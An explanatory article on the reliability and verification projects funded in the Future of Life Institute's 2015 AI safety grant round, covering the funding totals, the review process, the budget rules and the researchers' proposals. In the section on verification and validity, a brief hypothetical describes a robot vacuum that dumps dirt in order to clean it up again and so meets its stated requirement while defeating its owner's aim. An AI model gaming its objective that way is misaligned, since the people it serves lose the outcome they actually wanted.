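# Reliability and verification projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grant program

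## The 2015 grant round and the research it paid for

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies, ran the first open grant competition for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, supplied most of the money, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied the rest. FLI received nearly 300 applications and chose 37, on subjects as varied as autonomous weapons, tax policy and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

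Ten of the 37 projects addressed the plainer engineering problem of whether an AI system will work reliably. Some studied how learning systems fail when their surroundings change or someone attacks them. Others tried to prove mathematically that software does what its designers intended. Established computer scientists led most of the ten projects, and all ten together received about $1.6 million.

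### From Puerto Rico to the first payments

The competition grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015, where 79 people met for three days of talks on the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the conference led to an open letter, a list of research priorities and a large donation.

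The letter called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,600 people signed it, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Musk gave those signatures as his reason for pledging $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported the pledge on 15 January. The list of priorities later appeared as an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey oversaw the grants for FLI, and Max Tegmark was FLI's president. FLI based its request for proposals ("the call") on the list.

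Tegmark (2015) named the 37 teams "recommended for funding" in *And the winners are…* on 1 July 2015. Most projects were to start by September 2015, and FLI planned to support them for up to three years. Most of the 2015 payments covered only the first stage of a project, and money for the remaining one or two years depended on success. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced a second round, also funded from Musk's original $10 million. This narrower round covered the safety and strategy of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do).

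### Why the totals differ

Anyone who looks up the size of the 2015 round will find at least three figures, $11 million, about $7 million and $6.5 million.

The $11 million in the title of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* combines $10 million from Elon Musk with $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. FLI planned to give about $7 million of this to 37 research teams and to keep the other $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

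The $7 million came from both Musk and Open Philanthropy. FLI had planned to award about $6 million of Musk's donation in this round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, and Open Philanthropy added its contribution after working with FLI on the review of proposals. Together, the two amounts come to about $7.19 million, close to the $7.1 million that FLI reported as awarded. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates Open Philanthropy's grant to August 2015, so the July announcement included money that became official a month later. Some press coverage, including Vanian's *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (2015), described the full $7 million as part of Musk's gift.

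The 37 recommended amounts itemized in FLI's annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is less than either figure. Of this, 32 research projects account for $4,756,023, one research center for $1,500,000, and four conference and education grants for $448,807. The $6.5 million on FLI's archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, is lower still, but only by about $200,000. The most likely reason, though this is a guess, is that FLI recommended more than it finally paid, since a project that stopped early would not have drawn its later installments. The itemized total is the best base for percentages because a reader can check it line by line.

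Applicants asked for $105 million, about sixteen times the amount FLI recommended awarding. FLI spent $2.9 million on all its activities in 2015, and 89 percent of that went to the grants.

### Machine learning in 2015

Most of the ten projects concerned machine learning, which means building a program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. By 2015 the approach worked well on several separate tasks, and Russell and colleagues counted speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and autonomous vehicles among its successes. They added that such systems were moving from the laboratory to the market, where even a small gain in performance could be worth a lot of money.

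Many of the gains came from deep neural networks. Such a network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs fit the examples. Researchers did not understand well why this worked. Fuxin Li led one of the ten projects, *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, and wrote in its summary on the Future of Life Institute's site that good results took months of manual tuning and that the finished networks were often not robust.

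Dewey explained that a lot of AI research was aimed at better performance. According to Vanian, he compared AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and another is responsible for making sure it doesn't blow up. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, another of the ten, put it more strongly in the abstract of a 2017 talk, Galois' *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Anomaly Detection* (2017): "Virtually all AI research has focused on raw performance." Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scholarly society in the field, when he won the grant. His presidential address, published as Dietterich (2017), *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, examined how an AI system can be robust when it lacks knowledge about the world.

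### Training data, test data and silent failure

A spam filter illustrates what worried these researchers. Suppose its developers collect 100,000 emails that people have labeled as spam or legitimate. They train the filter on 90,000 and set aside the other 10,000 as test data. Because the filter did not influence which emails were chosen for testing and was not trained on them, the share of them it mislabels is a fair estimate of how often it will mislabel new mail.

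It is possible to say how good an estimate. Write x for an email, y for its correct label and p(x, y) for the probability distribution that the emails come from. If the n test emails are independent draws from p, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε:

P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

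With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007, so a filter that mislabels 3 percent of the test emails almost certainly mislabels less than 5 percent of all emails from the same source. Guarantees about a learning procedure, made before anyone tests the model it produces, are much harder to get. Russell and colleagues noted that they tend to require impossibly large samples.

The calculation holds only for emails from the same source. Suppose the developers trained the filter on mail from a law firm and then sell it to a hospital, where legitimate messages are full of drug names and doses. The hospital's mail has a different distribution, q(x, y), so the 3 percent figure no longer applies. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. If people at both places would label any given email the same way and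 only the mix of emails has changed, it is a covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), but q(y | x) equals p(y | x). If people start marking a newsletter they used to welcome as spam, the relation between email and label has changed. That is harder to correct for because the old labels are now wrong.

The hospital gets no warning of the mistake, whereas an ordinary program that receives a file in the wrong format will usually stop with an error message. The filter divides its probability between "spam" and "legitimate" and has no third label for mail unlike anything in its training data, so it may well mark a prescription as spam with 98 percent confidence. Percy Liang of Stanford University made this problem the center of a proposal to FLI. According to the abstract in FLI's archive, learning algorithms rely on "a tacit assumption that training and test conditions are similar", and when the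 assumption breaks, the failures are often silent. Liang's examples are mundane, such as a change in users' preferences or a sensor that blacks out. This kind of failure doesn't require superintelligence, and while losing an email is a nuisance, a similar failure in a self-driving car could kill someone.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, whereas distribution shift happens by accident. If a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat, an attacker can often get it to label the photograph as something else by changing the brightness of each pixel by an amount too small to see. More formally, if f(x) is the network's label for the image x, the attacker looks for an image x′ within a small distance r of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), although any person would give both images the same label.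 In his proposal summary, Li cited recent studies in which changes that people could not see significantly raised the error rate.

A good test score is little evidence that a model can withstand an attack. Test data measure how often a model errs on inputs drawn at random, while an attacker searches for the rare input that causes an error. An attacker may also tamper with the training data, a method called data poisoning. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne proposed tools for measuring a system's exposure to both kinds of attack, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*.

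The problem persisted after the grant ended. The ML Anthology lists *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) among Rubinstein's recent papers. "Certified" refers to a certificate, which is a proof or computed bound showing that an error cannot exceed a stated size under stated assumptions.

### Verification and validity

Verification means proving that a system satisfies a stated formal property in every case the proof covers. For an elevator controller, the property might be that the car never moves while its doors are open. A tester could try ten thousand sequences of button presses and still miss the one that breaks the rule, whereas a proof covers all of them. By 2015, engineers had already verified some serious software. Russell and colleagues pointed to seL4, an operating system core that its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification.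 Proofs of that size are too long for people to check reliably, so researchers often write them in a proof assistant, software that checks every step.

A particular reason to want proofs for learning software is that its bugs are easy to miss. In the summary of their Future of Life Institute project, *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, Alex Aiken's team at Stanford observed that AI systems seem to "degrade gracefully" under many kinds of programming error. A wrong sign in a formula, for example, may make the answers only somewhat worse, and the developers may blame the data.

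A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". In the elevator example, φ includes the assumption that the door sensor works, and ψ is the rule about the doors. If the sensor sticks, the theorem remains true, but the elevator may move with its doors open. Russell and colleagues argued that AI systems are especially exposed to the risk of false assumptions because a robot or a car operates in surroundings that its designer only partly knows.

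The requirement ψ can also be wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The robot meets its requirement perfectly, but its owner wanted a clean floor. Validity is the question of whether a system that meets its requirements also does what people want. Russell and colleagues summarize verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" No proof can fully settle validity, because nobody has a formal definition of "what people want" to check ψ against.

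The learning projects resemble the proof projects in that both deal with conditional guarantees. The spam filter's 3 percent holds only under an assumption φ, which is that new mail comes from the same distribution as the test mail. Much of the work on distribution shift tries to weaken that assumption or detect when it has failed.

### The ten projects

The amounts below are those FLI recommended in 2015. The institutions are those of the principal investigators (the lead researchers) at the time of the award.

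| Principal investigator | Institution | Project title | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness | $255,160 | Keep models accurate across a range of conditions and detect failures during use |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents | $250,000 | Estimate probabilities at scale with a guaranteed limit on the error |
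| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | $200,000 | Act cautiously in situations that the designers did not foresee |
| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems | $200,000 | Reduce the effort of proving AI-based cars, aircraft and robots safe |
| Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA, Switzerland | Experience-based AI (EXPAI) | $196,650 | Keep self-improving systems within limits by testing each change against experience |
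| Brian Ziebart | University of Illinois at Chicago | Towards Safer Inductive Learning | $134,247 | Make learning from examples safer when the examples are unrepresentative |
| Fuxin Li | Georgia Tech | Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong | $121,642 | Estimate how far to trust each prediction of an image-recognition network |
| Alex Aiken | Stanford | Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems | $100,813 | Prove that inference software obeys the laws of probability |
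| Benjamin Rubinstein | University of Melbourne | Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems | $98,532 | Build tools that measure how vulnerable a learning system is to attack |
| Ramana Kumar | University of Cambridge | Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | $36,750 | Build toy agents that reason formally about changes to themselves |
| **Total** | | | **$1,593,794** | |

Li had moved to Oregon State University by the time of the Future of Life Institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017).

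The ten projects received 23.8 percent of the round's funding. Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford received 22.4 percent in a single $1.5 million grant for a center on AI strategy and policy, $93,794 less than the ten projects combined. Oxford was to share that money with Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Liang's grant, the largest of the ten, comes to about $85,000 a year if spread over three years.

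Which projects count as "reliability and verification" is partly a matter of judgment. Long Ouyang's project on getting computers to write the programs people actually want ($99,750) was explicitly about validity, and including it would raise the share to 25.3 percent. Kumar and Steunebrink were concerned with future machines that rewrite themselves, and excluding their projects would lower the share to 20.3 percent. FLI funded both, although they disagreed about method. Kumar wanted to find out how far formal proof could go with such machines. In the project summary in FLI's announcement, Steunebrink dismissed the proof-based approach as resting on unrealistic assumptions and "thus not proving much at all".

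## How the call was written and the winners chosen

FLI released the call on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk's pledge became public, and announced the winners on 1 July, according to Revathi Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016). In those 160 days, a mostly volunteer organization had to define a subject no funder had defined before, find reviewers, read almost 300 proposals and agree on a ranking. Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, thought it would have gone better with more time and more advance planning.

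### The two tests in the call

The Future of Life Institute offered about $6 million. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) allocated most of this to project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, each supporting a small group of researchers for up to three years. Center grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million were for new institutions studying AI policy. Reviewers were to judge every proposal on how "topical" and "impactful" it was.

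Proposals counted as on topic if they aimed to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and not simply more capable. This distinction is hard to draw in reliability research. For example, a vision system that makes fewer mistakes in fog is both more robust and more capable. FLI gave no rule for such cases, and some applicants complained that they couldn't tell what was eligible. Open Philanthropy thought this was partly unavoidable because the topic was so new.

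Among the topical proposals, FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". A proposal could qualify by addressing advanced future AI directly, or by addressing a present-day problem whose solution was a likely first step toward solving the long-term ones. Most of the ten reliability projects qualified only under the second criterion, which let a specialist in image recognition or aircraft control apply without holding any view on superintelligence. Reviewers could hardly enforce that criterion, since almost any work on reliability might be a first step and nobody would know for decades whether it was. FLI's main safeguard was a warning to applicants against relabeling their existing research.

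The test of impact was "expected positive impact per dollar". FLI listed eight factors, including originality, feasibility, the qualifications of the team and the effect of a grant on someone's career. The most informative one was a high product of the likelihood of success and the importance of success. Put as a formula, which FLI did not do, a proposal's score is roughly

score = (probability of success × value if successful) / cost

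A project with a 10 percent chance of producing something worth 100 units therefore ties with an equally expensive project that is certain to produce something worth 10, so long shots can compete. Because expected value is divided by budget, a team that doubles its request has to double the expected value of its research to rank the same. The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals*, a set of answers to applicants' questions, said that there was no maximum request, but that a proposal's inappropriately high budget could end up "effectively pricing it out of the market".

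Credentials counted for less than usual. FLI accepted independent researchers, required no earlier publications on the subject and said that the lack of an academic post would not disqualify anyone. This made sense for a field with hardly any specialists. Still, almost all the reliability money went to people at universities.

### Money that other funders would not give

FLI wanted its grants to "complement, not supplement, conventional funding". It told applicants that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic computer science in the United States, or for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The same applied to corporate research funding. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a grant that only replaces an NSF grant adds no research.

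Taken literally, this rule would have excluded some of the people best able to work on verification and robustness. Russell and his co-authors included two DARPA programs among the examples of good verification and security work in their list of research priorities: HACMS, which built high-assurance software for military vehicles and other systems, and SAFE, which designed hardware and software together to shut out common attacks. An established verification researcher was therefore quite likely to be a good candidate for DARPA funding.

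The panel evidently did not take it literally. GiveWell, which published Open Philanthropy's account of its grant, reported that some of the winners would fairly likely have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. Francesca Rossi, a winner who was then president of the main international AI conference body, said in Revathi Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) that other international funding lacked the program's emphasis on safety and on combining disciplines.

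FLI also capped overhead, which is what a university adds to the direct cost of research to cover buildings, administration and other general costs, at 15 percent. American universities usually charge federal agencies far more. With 15 percent overhead, a $250,000 grant leaves about $217,000 for the research itself. If the university added 50 percent instead, the same research would require a grant of about $326,000. The cap therefore let Musk's money fund more research, but the university had to agree to absorb the difference. Some applicants did not know whether it was their job to persuade the university, or when to raise the issue. FLI offered to suggest other organizations that could administer a grant if a university refused.

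The call forecast that roughly 50 percent of the money would go to computer science, 20 percent to policy, 15 percent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent to education. FLI said it would adjust these shares to the applications it received. Judging by the titles of the 37 awards in FLI's annual report, about 60 percent went to computer science and 33 percent to policy, law, ethics, economics and forecasting combined, with most of that 33 percent going to the Oxford center. Conferences and education got 7 percent, less than half of the 15 percent forecast for education.

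### What the research agenda asked for

The research priorities that accompanied the call, written by Russell and colleagues, are dated 23 January 2015, a day after the call's release. They divide the computer science of robust AI into verification, validity, security and control, and discuss each in the short term and the long term. Control means keeping meaningful human authority over a system after it starts running. Most of the ten reliability projects belong under verification, validity or security.

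The main hope for verification was to prove properties of a system's parts and then combine the proofs. If one module of a self-driving car guarantees that its distance estimates are accurate to within a meter, and another guarantees safe braking whenever the estimates are that accurate, together they guarantee safe braking. Russell and colleagues believed this could work for AI systems with clearly separated components. For more complicated designs, in which deliberate planning and quick reactions overlap, they said researchers still lacked a formal "algebra" for describing and comparing the possible designs.

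Because the real world cannot be fully modeled, they also suggested proving that a robot behaves correctly given the information it has, rather than that it behaves well in its surroundings. For example, one might prove that a car brakes whenever its sensors report an obstacle. The proof would hold on any road, however unusual, but it would not cover obstacles that the sensors missed.

Two other items on the list correspond closely to later grants. One was the standard problem of proving that a program correctly implements the intended learning algorithm, which is close to what Aiken's team proposed for inference software. The other was verifying physical systems under computer control, such as cars and aircraft, where Russell and colleagues cited a 2010 book by Platzer.

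The long-term discussion of verification concerned systems that rewrite themselves. Such a system might accept a new version of itself only after proving that the new version reasons soundly. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if both versions reason in the same formal system, the old one cannot simply prove that system sound. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this obstacle, and it motivated Ramana Kumar's small project at Cambridge.

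FLI also pointed applicants to a longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It suggested that formal proof might be the best method in principle but too expensive for whichever team gets to superintelligence first. In that case, it would help more to know which ordinary bugs are the most dangerous. The candidates included numerical overflows that don't show up in testing and appear only at larger scale, and bugs that vanish when a programmer tries to observe them. The proposed remedies included making programming languages raise an error on overflow by default and checking the quality of popular machine learning libraries.

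Under validity, Russell and colleagues observed that writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code. Their long-term discussion of validity came closest in the agenda to describing distribution shift. They asked how a learned version of a human concept would carry over, or fail to carry over, to "radically new contexts", and noted that little work existed on the question. They listed this as a long-term problem, although a spam filter moved from a law firm to a hospital already faces it. Liang, Dietterich and Ziebart won grants to work on the everyday version of the problem.

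The security discussion was mostly about keeping intruders out of computers. It covered secure hardware, machine learning for detecting break-ins and malicious software, and, in the long term, "containers" to confine an AI system whose behavior could not be trusted. It did not mention adversarial examples or data poisoning. Rubinstein's project on measuring exposure to both fit the one-line definition of security, preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", but none of the examples. The panel still selected it, consistent with FLI's statement to applicants that the lists were incomplete.

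Several people who shaped the agenda later won grants. Russell, its first author, received $342,727, the largest research project grant of the round. Dietterich, Rossi, David Parkes, Heather Roff and Bart Selman, who had given feedback on the draft, also won grants. Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, because anyone worth consulting about robust AI in January was likely to have a good proposal in March. But working on the agenda gave them an early view of what FLI was looking for.

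### From 300 proposals to 37

FLI split the review into two rounds to spare most applicants the work of writing a full proposal. Teams applying for project grants had until 1 March, 38 days after the call's release, to submit a summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget description of at most 200 words and the lead researcher's CV. Reviewers had about three weeks to read these submissions. FLI kept the reviewers' names confidential, as scientific funders usually do, and described those in the first round as mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some experts from industry. The annual report gives the number of grant reviewers as 16.

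On 30 March, Tegmark announced in *AI grant results* (2015) that FLI had invited "roughly the strongest quarter" of about 300 applicants to continue, which would be about 75 teams. They had until 17 May to submit a research plan of up to 15 pages, a detailed budget, a list of their other funding and the names of three referees. Each researcher could submit only one full proposal. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and a panel met in late June to rank them and adjust budgets. Peer review cost at most 2 percent of FLI's 2015 spending, or about $58,000, judging by the breakdown in the annual report.

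About one in four applicants passed the first round, and about half of those won a grant, for an overall success rate of about 12 percent. Some finalists withdrew, so slightly more than half of those who stayed won one.

The weak point of this design is the first round, which eliminated about 225 teams based on one page of text each. A page is enough to spot an off-topic proposal, but probably not enough to tell a good technical idea from a decent one. Open Philanthropy's part in the review provides a small piece of evidence on this.

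### Open Philanthropy and Dario Amodei

Open Philanthropy had not yet decided to give any money when the review began. It hoped that the possibility of its funding would persuade FLI to let it take part, and FLI agreed. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei also joined the review panel.

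In a review written a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reported that Amodei had argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and that ten of them advanced. Four of the ten eventually won grants, and the panel rejected four others. The remaining two were either rejected or withdrawn, but Open Philanthropy could not tell which from its notes. It believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without Amodei's support.

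If that is right, the other first-round reviewers would have discarded all ten proposals, yet four of them won. That is 40 percent, against about 50 percent for the finalists as a whole, and with numbers this small the difference isn't meaningful. This suggests that the first round was rejecting proposals about as good as many of those it kept, and that there may have been more of them among the 225. The comparison may be biased, however, because Amodei was still on the panel when it made the final decisions and may have gone on supporting the same proposals.

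Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It set the final amount at the June meeting, choosing enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cutoff before this money arrived. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI could have funded the additional projects without the money. Later it was less sure, because the panel might have kept some of them by cutting other grants.

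Open Philanthropy was both a partner and a possible donor, which caused some friction. FLI was supposed to tell Open Philanthropy about weaknesses in the proposals, but it also had a reason to make them look good because it was trying to raise money from Open Philanthropy. After the first round, FLI shared an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of its reviewers. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals themselves, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the estimate.

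Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Dewey, who administered the competition, was a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, one of the people deciding on the grant. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Some applicants were concerned about who sat on the review panel, and Lempel passed this on to FLI. FLI did not name its reviewers, so outsiders could not check whether the concern was justified.

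### The $2 million a year problem

Musk's $6 million came with the condition that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount in each year of their project, and the projects were all due to start at about the same time, so FLI could spend the full $6 million only if every project lasted three years.

Suppose FLI commits the first year's $2 million as follows: $1 million to three-year projects, $500,000 to two-year projects and $500,000 to one-year projects.

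| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year projects | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Two-year projects | $500,000 | $500,000 | – | $1,000,000 |
| One-year projects | $500,000 | – | – | $500,000 |
| Unused | – | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |

A quarter of the money is left over, even though good proposals are waiting, because those proposals also need money in year 1 and all of that year's money is already committed. In general, FLI can spend at most $2 million × D, where D is the average project length in years, weighted by each project's first-year cost. In the example, D is 2.25, which gives $4.5 million.

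Lempel worked on this with FLI and the applicants. One remedy was to spread short projects over more years. A one-year project costing $90,000 uses $90,000 of the scarce first-year money. Spread over three years, it uses only $30,000 of it, which frees $60,000 a year for another three-year project worth $180,000. Many of the teams asked to do this agreed, and Open Philanthropy estimated that about ten projects would have lost some value without Lempel's work on their budgets. The other remedy was to pay for short projects directly with Open Philanthropy's own money, which was not subject to the yearly limit.

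Stretching a grant makes hiring harder, because someone who planned to employ a postdoctoral researcher for a year can't easily employ one for a third of their time over three years. Letting some projects start in the second or third year would have been simpler, but FLI had set a common start date of 1 September 2015 in the call.

The structure of the funding also meant that FLI issued its "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants. FLI had wanted to decide yearly anyway, and had warned applicants that the annual report was "not pro-forma" and that a committee would probably cut some grants, end others and enlarge a few. Yearly decisions are a sensible way for a funder to move money toward what works. But doctoral students need several years of support, and grantees reported that one-year grants made it harder to plan their hiring and get their universities to approve it. Open Philanthropy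 concluded that real multi-year grants would have been better, though it considered this a minor lesson.

### Advice to ask for less

After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists about their budgets. It said there were so many good applications that the final reviewers would be inclined to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. It expected a much higher success rate at $250,000 than at $500,000, and another significant increase at $100,000. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget", the email urged. FLI was now recommending $100,000, which the call had given as the bottom of the normal range.

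FLI had several reasons to make many small grants. Nobody knew which lines of research would matter. Low overhead meant that more of each dollar went to research than with a federal grant. FLI also told finalists that it hoped to offer follow-up grants "in the near future", so a team could start small and grow. That last reason was weakened when the next round came only in 2018 and was much narrower.

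The awards were small. Of the 32 research projects, ten received less than $100,000 and only three more than $250,000, with a median of about $130,000. Applicants in the first round had asked for about $350,000 on average, although that figure includes the much larger requests for centers. The budgets of the rejected finalists are not public, so it is impossible to say whether a small budget improved a team's chances.

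Open Philanthropy was surprised to find that many of the three-year projects cost around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. A professor with that much money can add a topic to an existing group's work but can't build a new group. The small grants probably made it more tempting to continue research already under way.

The budget advice also made applying less attractive. For a researcher at a leading university, a 15-page proposal took weeks to write, and the reward was now an even chance of perhaps $100,000. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing for this reason. They stayed, but other applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget advice was part of the reason, but it never got to ask them.

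Open Philanthropy also suspected that the withdrawals were part of the reason the winners included so little deep learning, by then the fastest-moving part of the field. Li's is the only one of the 37 project titles that mentions a deep network. The research agenda may have contributed too. Its discussion of research priorities never uses the term "deep learning" and mentions neural networks once, to note that some work existed on verifying them. Deep learning researchers who read it in January 2015 would have found much more about logic, specifications and control theory than about their own subject. They could also get well-paid work in industry, unlike most people in formal verification. There isn't enough evidence to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

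Open Philanthropy concluded that it should have people from the relevant field read the application materials, and every message to applicants, before they go out. A machine learning professor could have predicted how colleagues would react to the budget email.

### A larger call ten years later

The Alignment Project, a recent program of similar design, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with a coalition of other governments, companies and charities. The institute's *The Alignment Project* says grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The first 60 projects, in eight countries, received their awards on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

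| | FLI, 2015 | Alignment Project, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | nearly 300 | more than 800 |
| Reached the second round | about 75 | 101 |
| Funded | 37 | 60 |
| Overall success rate | about 12% | about 7.5% |
| Total | $6.7 million recommended | about £27 million |
| Average award | about $181,000 | about £450,000 |

The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted about one application in eight, compared with FLI's one in four, and then funded 59 percent of the shortlist. As a result, fewer teams wrote full proposals that went unfunded. The stricter first cut also increased the risk of rejecting good ideas on the basis of a short text, although applicants had more room to explain themselves, with up to 500 words on the problem and another 500 on what they would deliver and when.

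According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted team also worked for about four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped improve the plan and budget. Sponsors naturally come to favor proposals they have worked on, so the institute kept sponsors off the final panel. FLI, by contrast, had told applicants for project grants not to expect significant feedback, and Amodei could support a proposal in the first round and vote on it in the second.

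The two programs differ most on money. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that the size of a request would not affect their chances as long as they justified it. The program also covered all eligible costs, including a project's share of rent and administration, so researchers did not have to ask their universities for a discount on those costs.

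The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after seeing progress reports, so a small organization had to fund the first salaries itself. Projects were supposed to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, and at a webinar in August 2025 one applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit anyone. The government was planning a second round when it announced the awards, but the institute has since closed applications and considers a similar program unlikely in 2026.

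## How computer scientists fitted their work to a safety call

FLI asked every finalist for two descriptions of the project, an abstract suitable for an academic journal and a summary for laypeople, each about 200 words long. Both are now public for all ten reliability projects. The researchers wrote them to persuade, and comparing the two gives a fair idea of what each team thought a safety funder wanted to read.

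The comparison can't show which wording helped applicants win grants, because the review panel also read the full research plans, which are not public, and GiveWell said it could not share the rejected proposals.

Only two of the ten researchers, Ramana Kumar and Bas Steunebrink, wrote about machines that surpass people in general. The other eight had to connect work on present-day systems to the call's long-term aims. Three of them used cars as an example in their summaries.

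### Building on a tool that works

André Platzer had already built KeYmaera, a program for proving the safety of systems in which a computer controls something that moves. In his abstract *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems*, published by the Future of Life Institute, he proposed to extend it. He noted that AI is entering cars, aircraft and robots, where bad decisions can hurt people. KeYmaera had already helped to analyze ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft that Platzer describes as AI-intensive, "albeit with non-negligible effort". That much effort is justified for a system in worldwide use but not for most others, so Platzer wanted to make the proofs require less of it.

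This is the most candid of the ten abstracts and shows exactly what the money is for. Platzer is vaguer about what difference AI makes. He mentions "additional challenges" in both texts but names only one, the flexibility of AI's decisions.

Stefano Ermon worked on probabilistic inference, which means calculating probabilities from a model. He borrowed the vocabulary of verification, promising "certificates" of accuracy, "as in formal verification". His example was a self-driving car estimating the probability that a pedestrian will cross the road. Existing methods were either accurate but too slow for large problems, or faster but without any guarantee. In the lay summary, Ermon warned that without guarantees nobody could rule out "catastrophic failures".

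Ermon acknowledged that safety also depends on having an accurate model, which his project did not address. If the car's model of pedestrians is wrong, the probability it calculates can be wrong even when a certificate guarantees that the calculation is precise. Open Philanthropy nevertheless presented the project as broader than Ermon had promised, giving it as its example of research on "calibration of uncertainty", which it described as a system's ability to tell how confident it is in a prediction.

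### Presenting a known weakness as a danger

Brian Ziebart and Percy Liang started from a weakness that statisticians already knew well. In his technical abstract, Ziebart proposes "an adversarial formulation for cost-sensitive prediction under covariate shift". He opens his lay summary with a person saying "I don't know", which he calls "a safe and appropriate answer" to many questions. He writes that people become less certain in unfamiliar situations, while AI systems tend to become more certain.

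The opening is very good because a reader who has never heard of covariate shift understands the problem at once and can see why it would be dangerous in a machine that acts on its own. Ziebart uses safety language mostly to present the project, though. "Safe" or "safer" appears in the title and lay summary but not in the technical abstract, where he writes about reliability and robustness.

Liang's lay summary and technical abstract differ more. In the lay summary, from the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, he describes a self-driving system that passes its tests but "does not understand the human values underlying the desired outputs". In the matching part of the technical abstract, he proposes "moment-based algorithms for learning latent-variable models", which use averages and similar statistics to infer hidden causes behind the data. Human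 values might be one such cause, but so might the topic of a news article, and Liang does not mention values again.

The rest of Liang's proposal matches its summary better. He wanted to train models that work across a family of conditions, and to detect during use when a model's assumptions had failed, so that it could switch to a fallback and "fail gracefully". These were ambitious goals for a $255,160 grant, and he compared them to the work of Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory.

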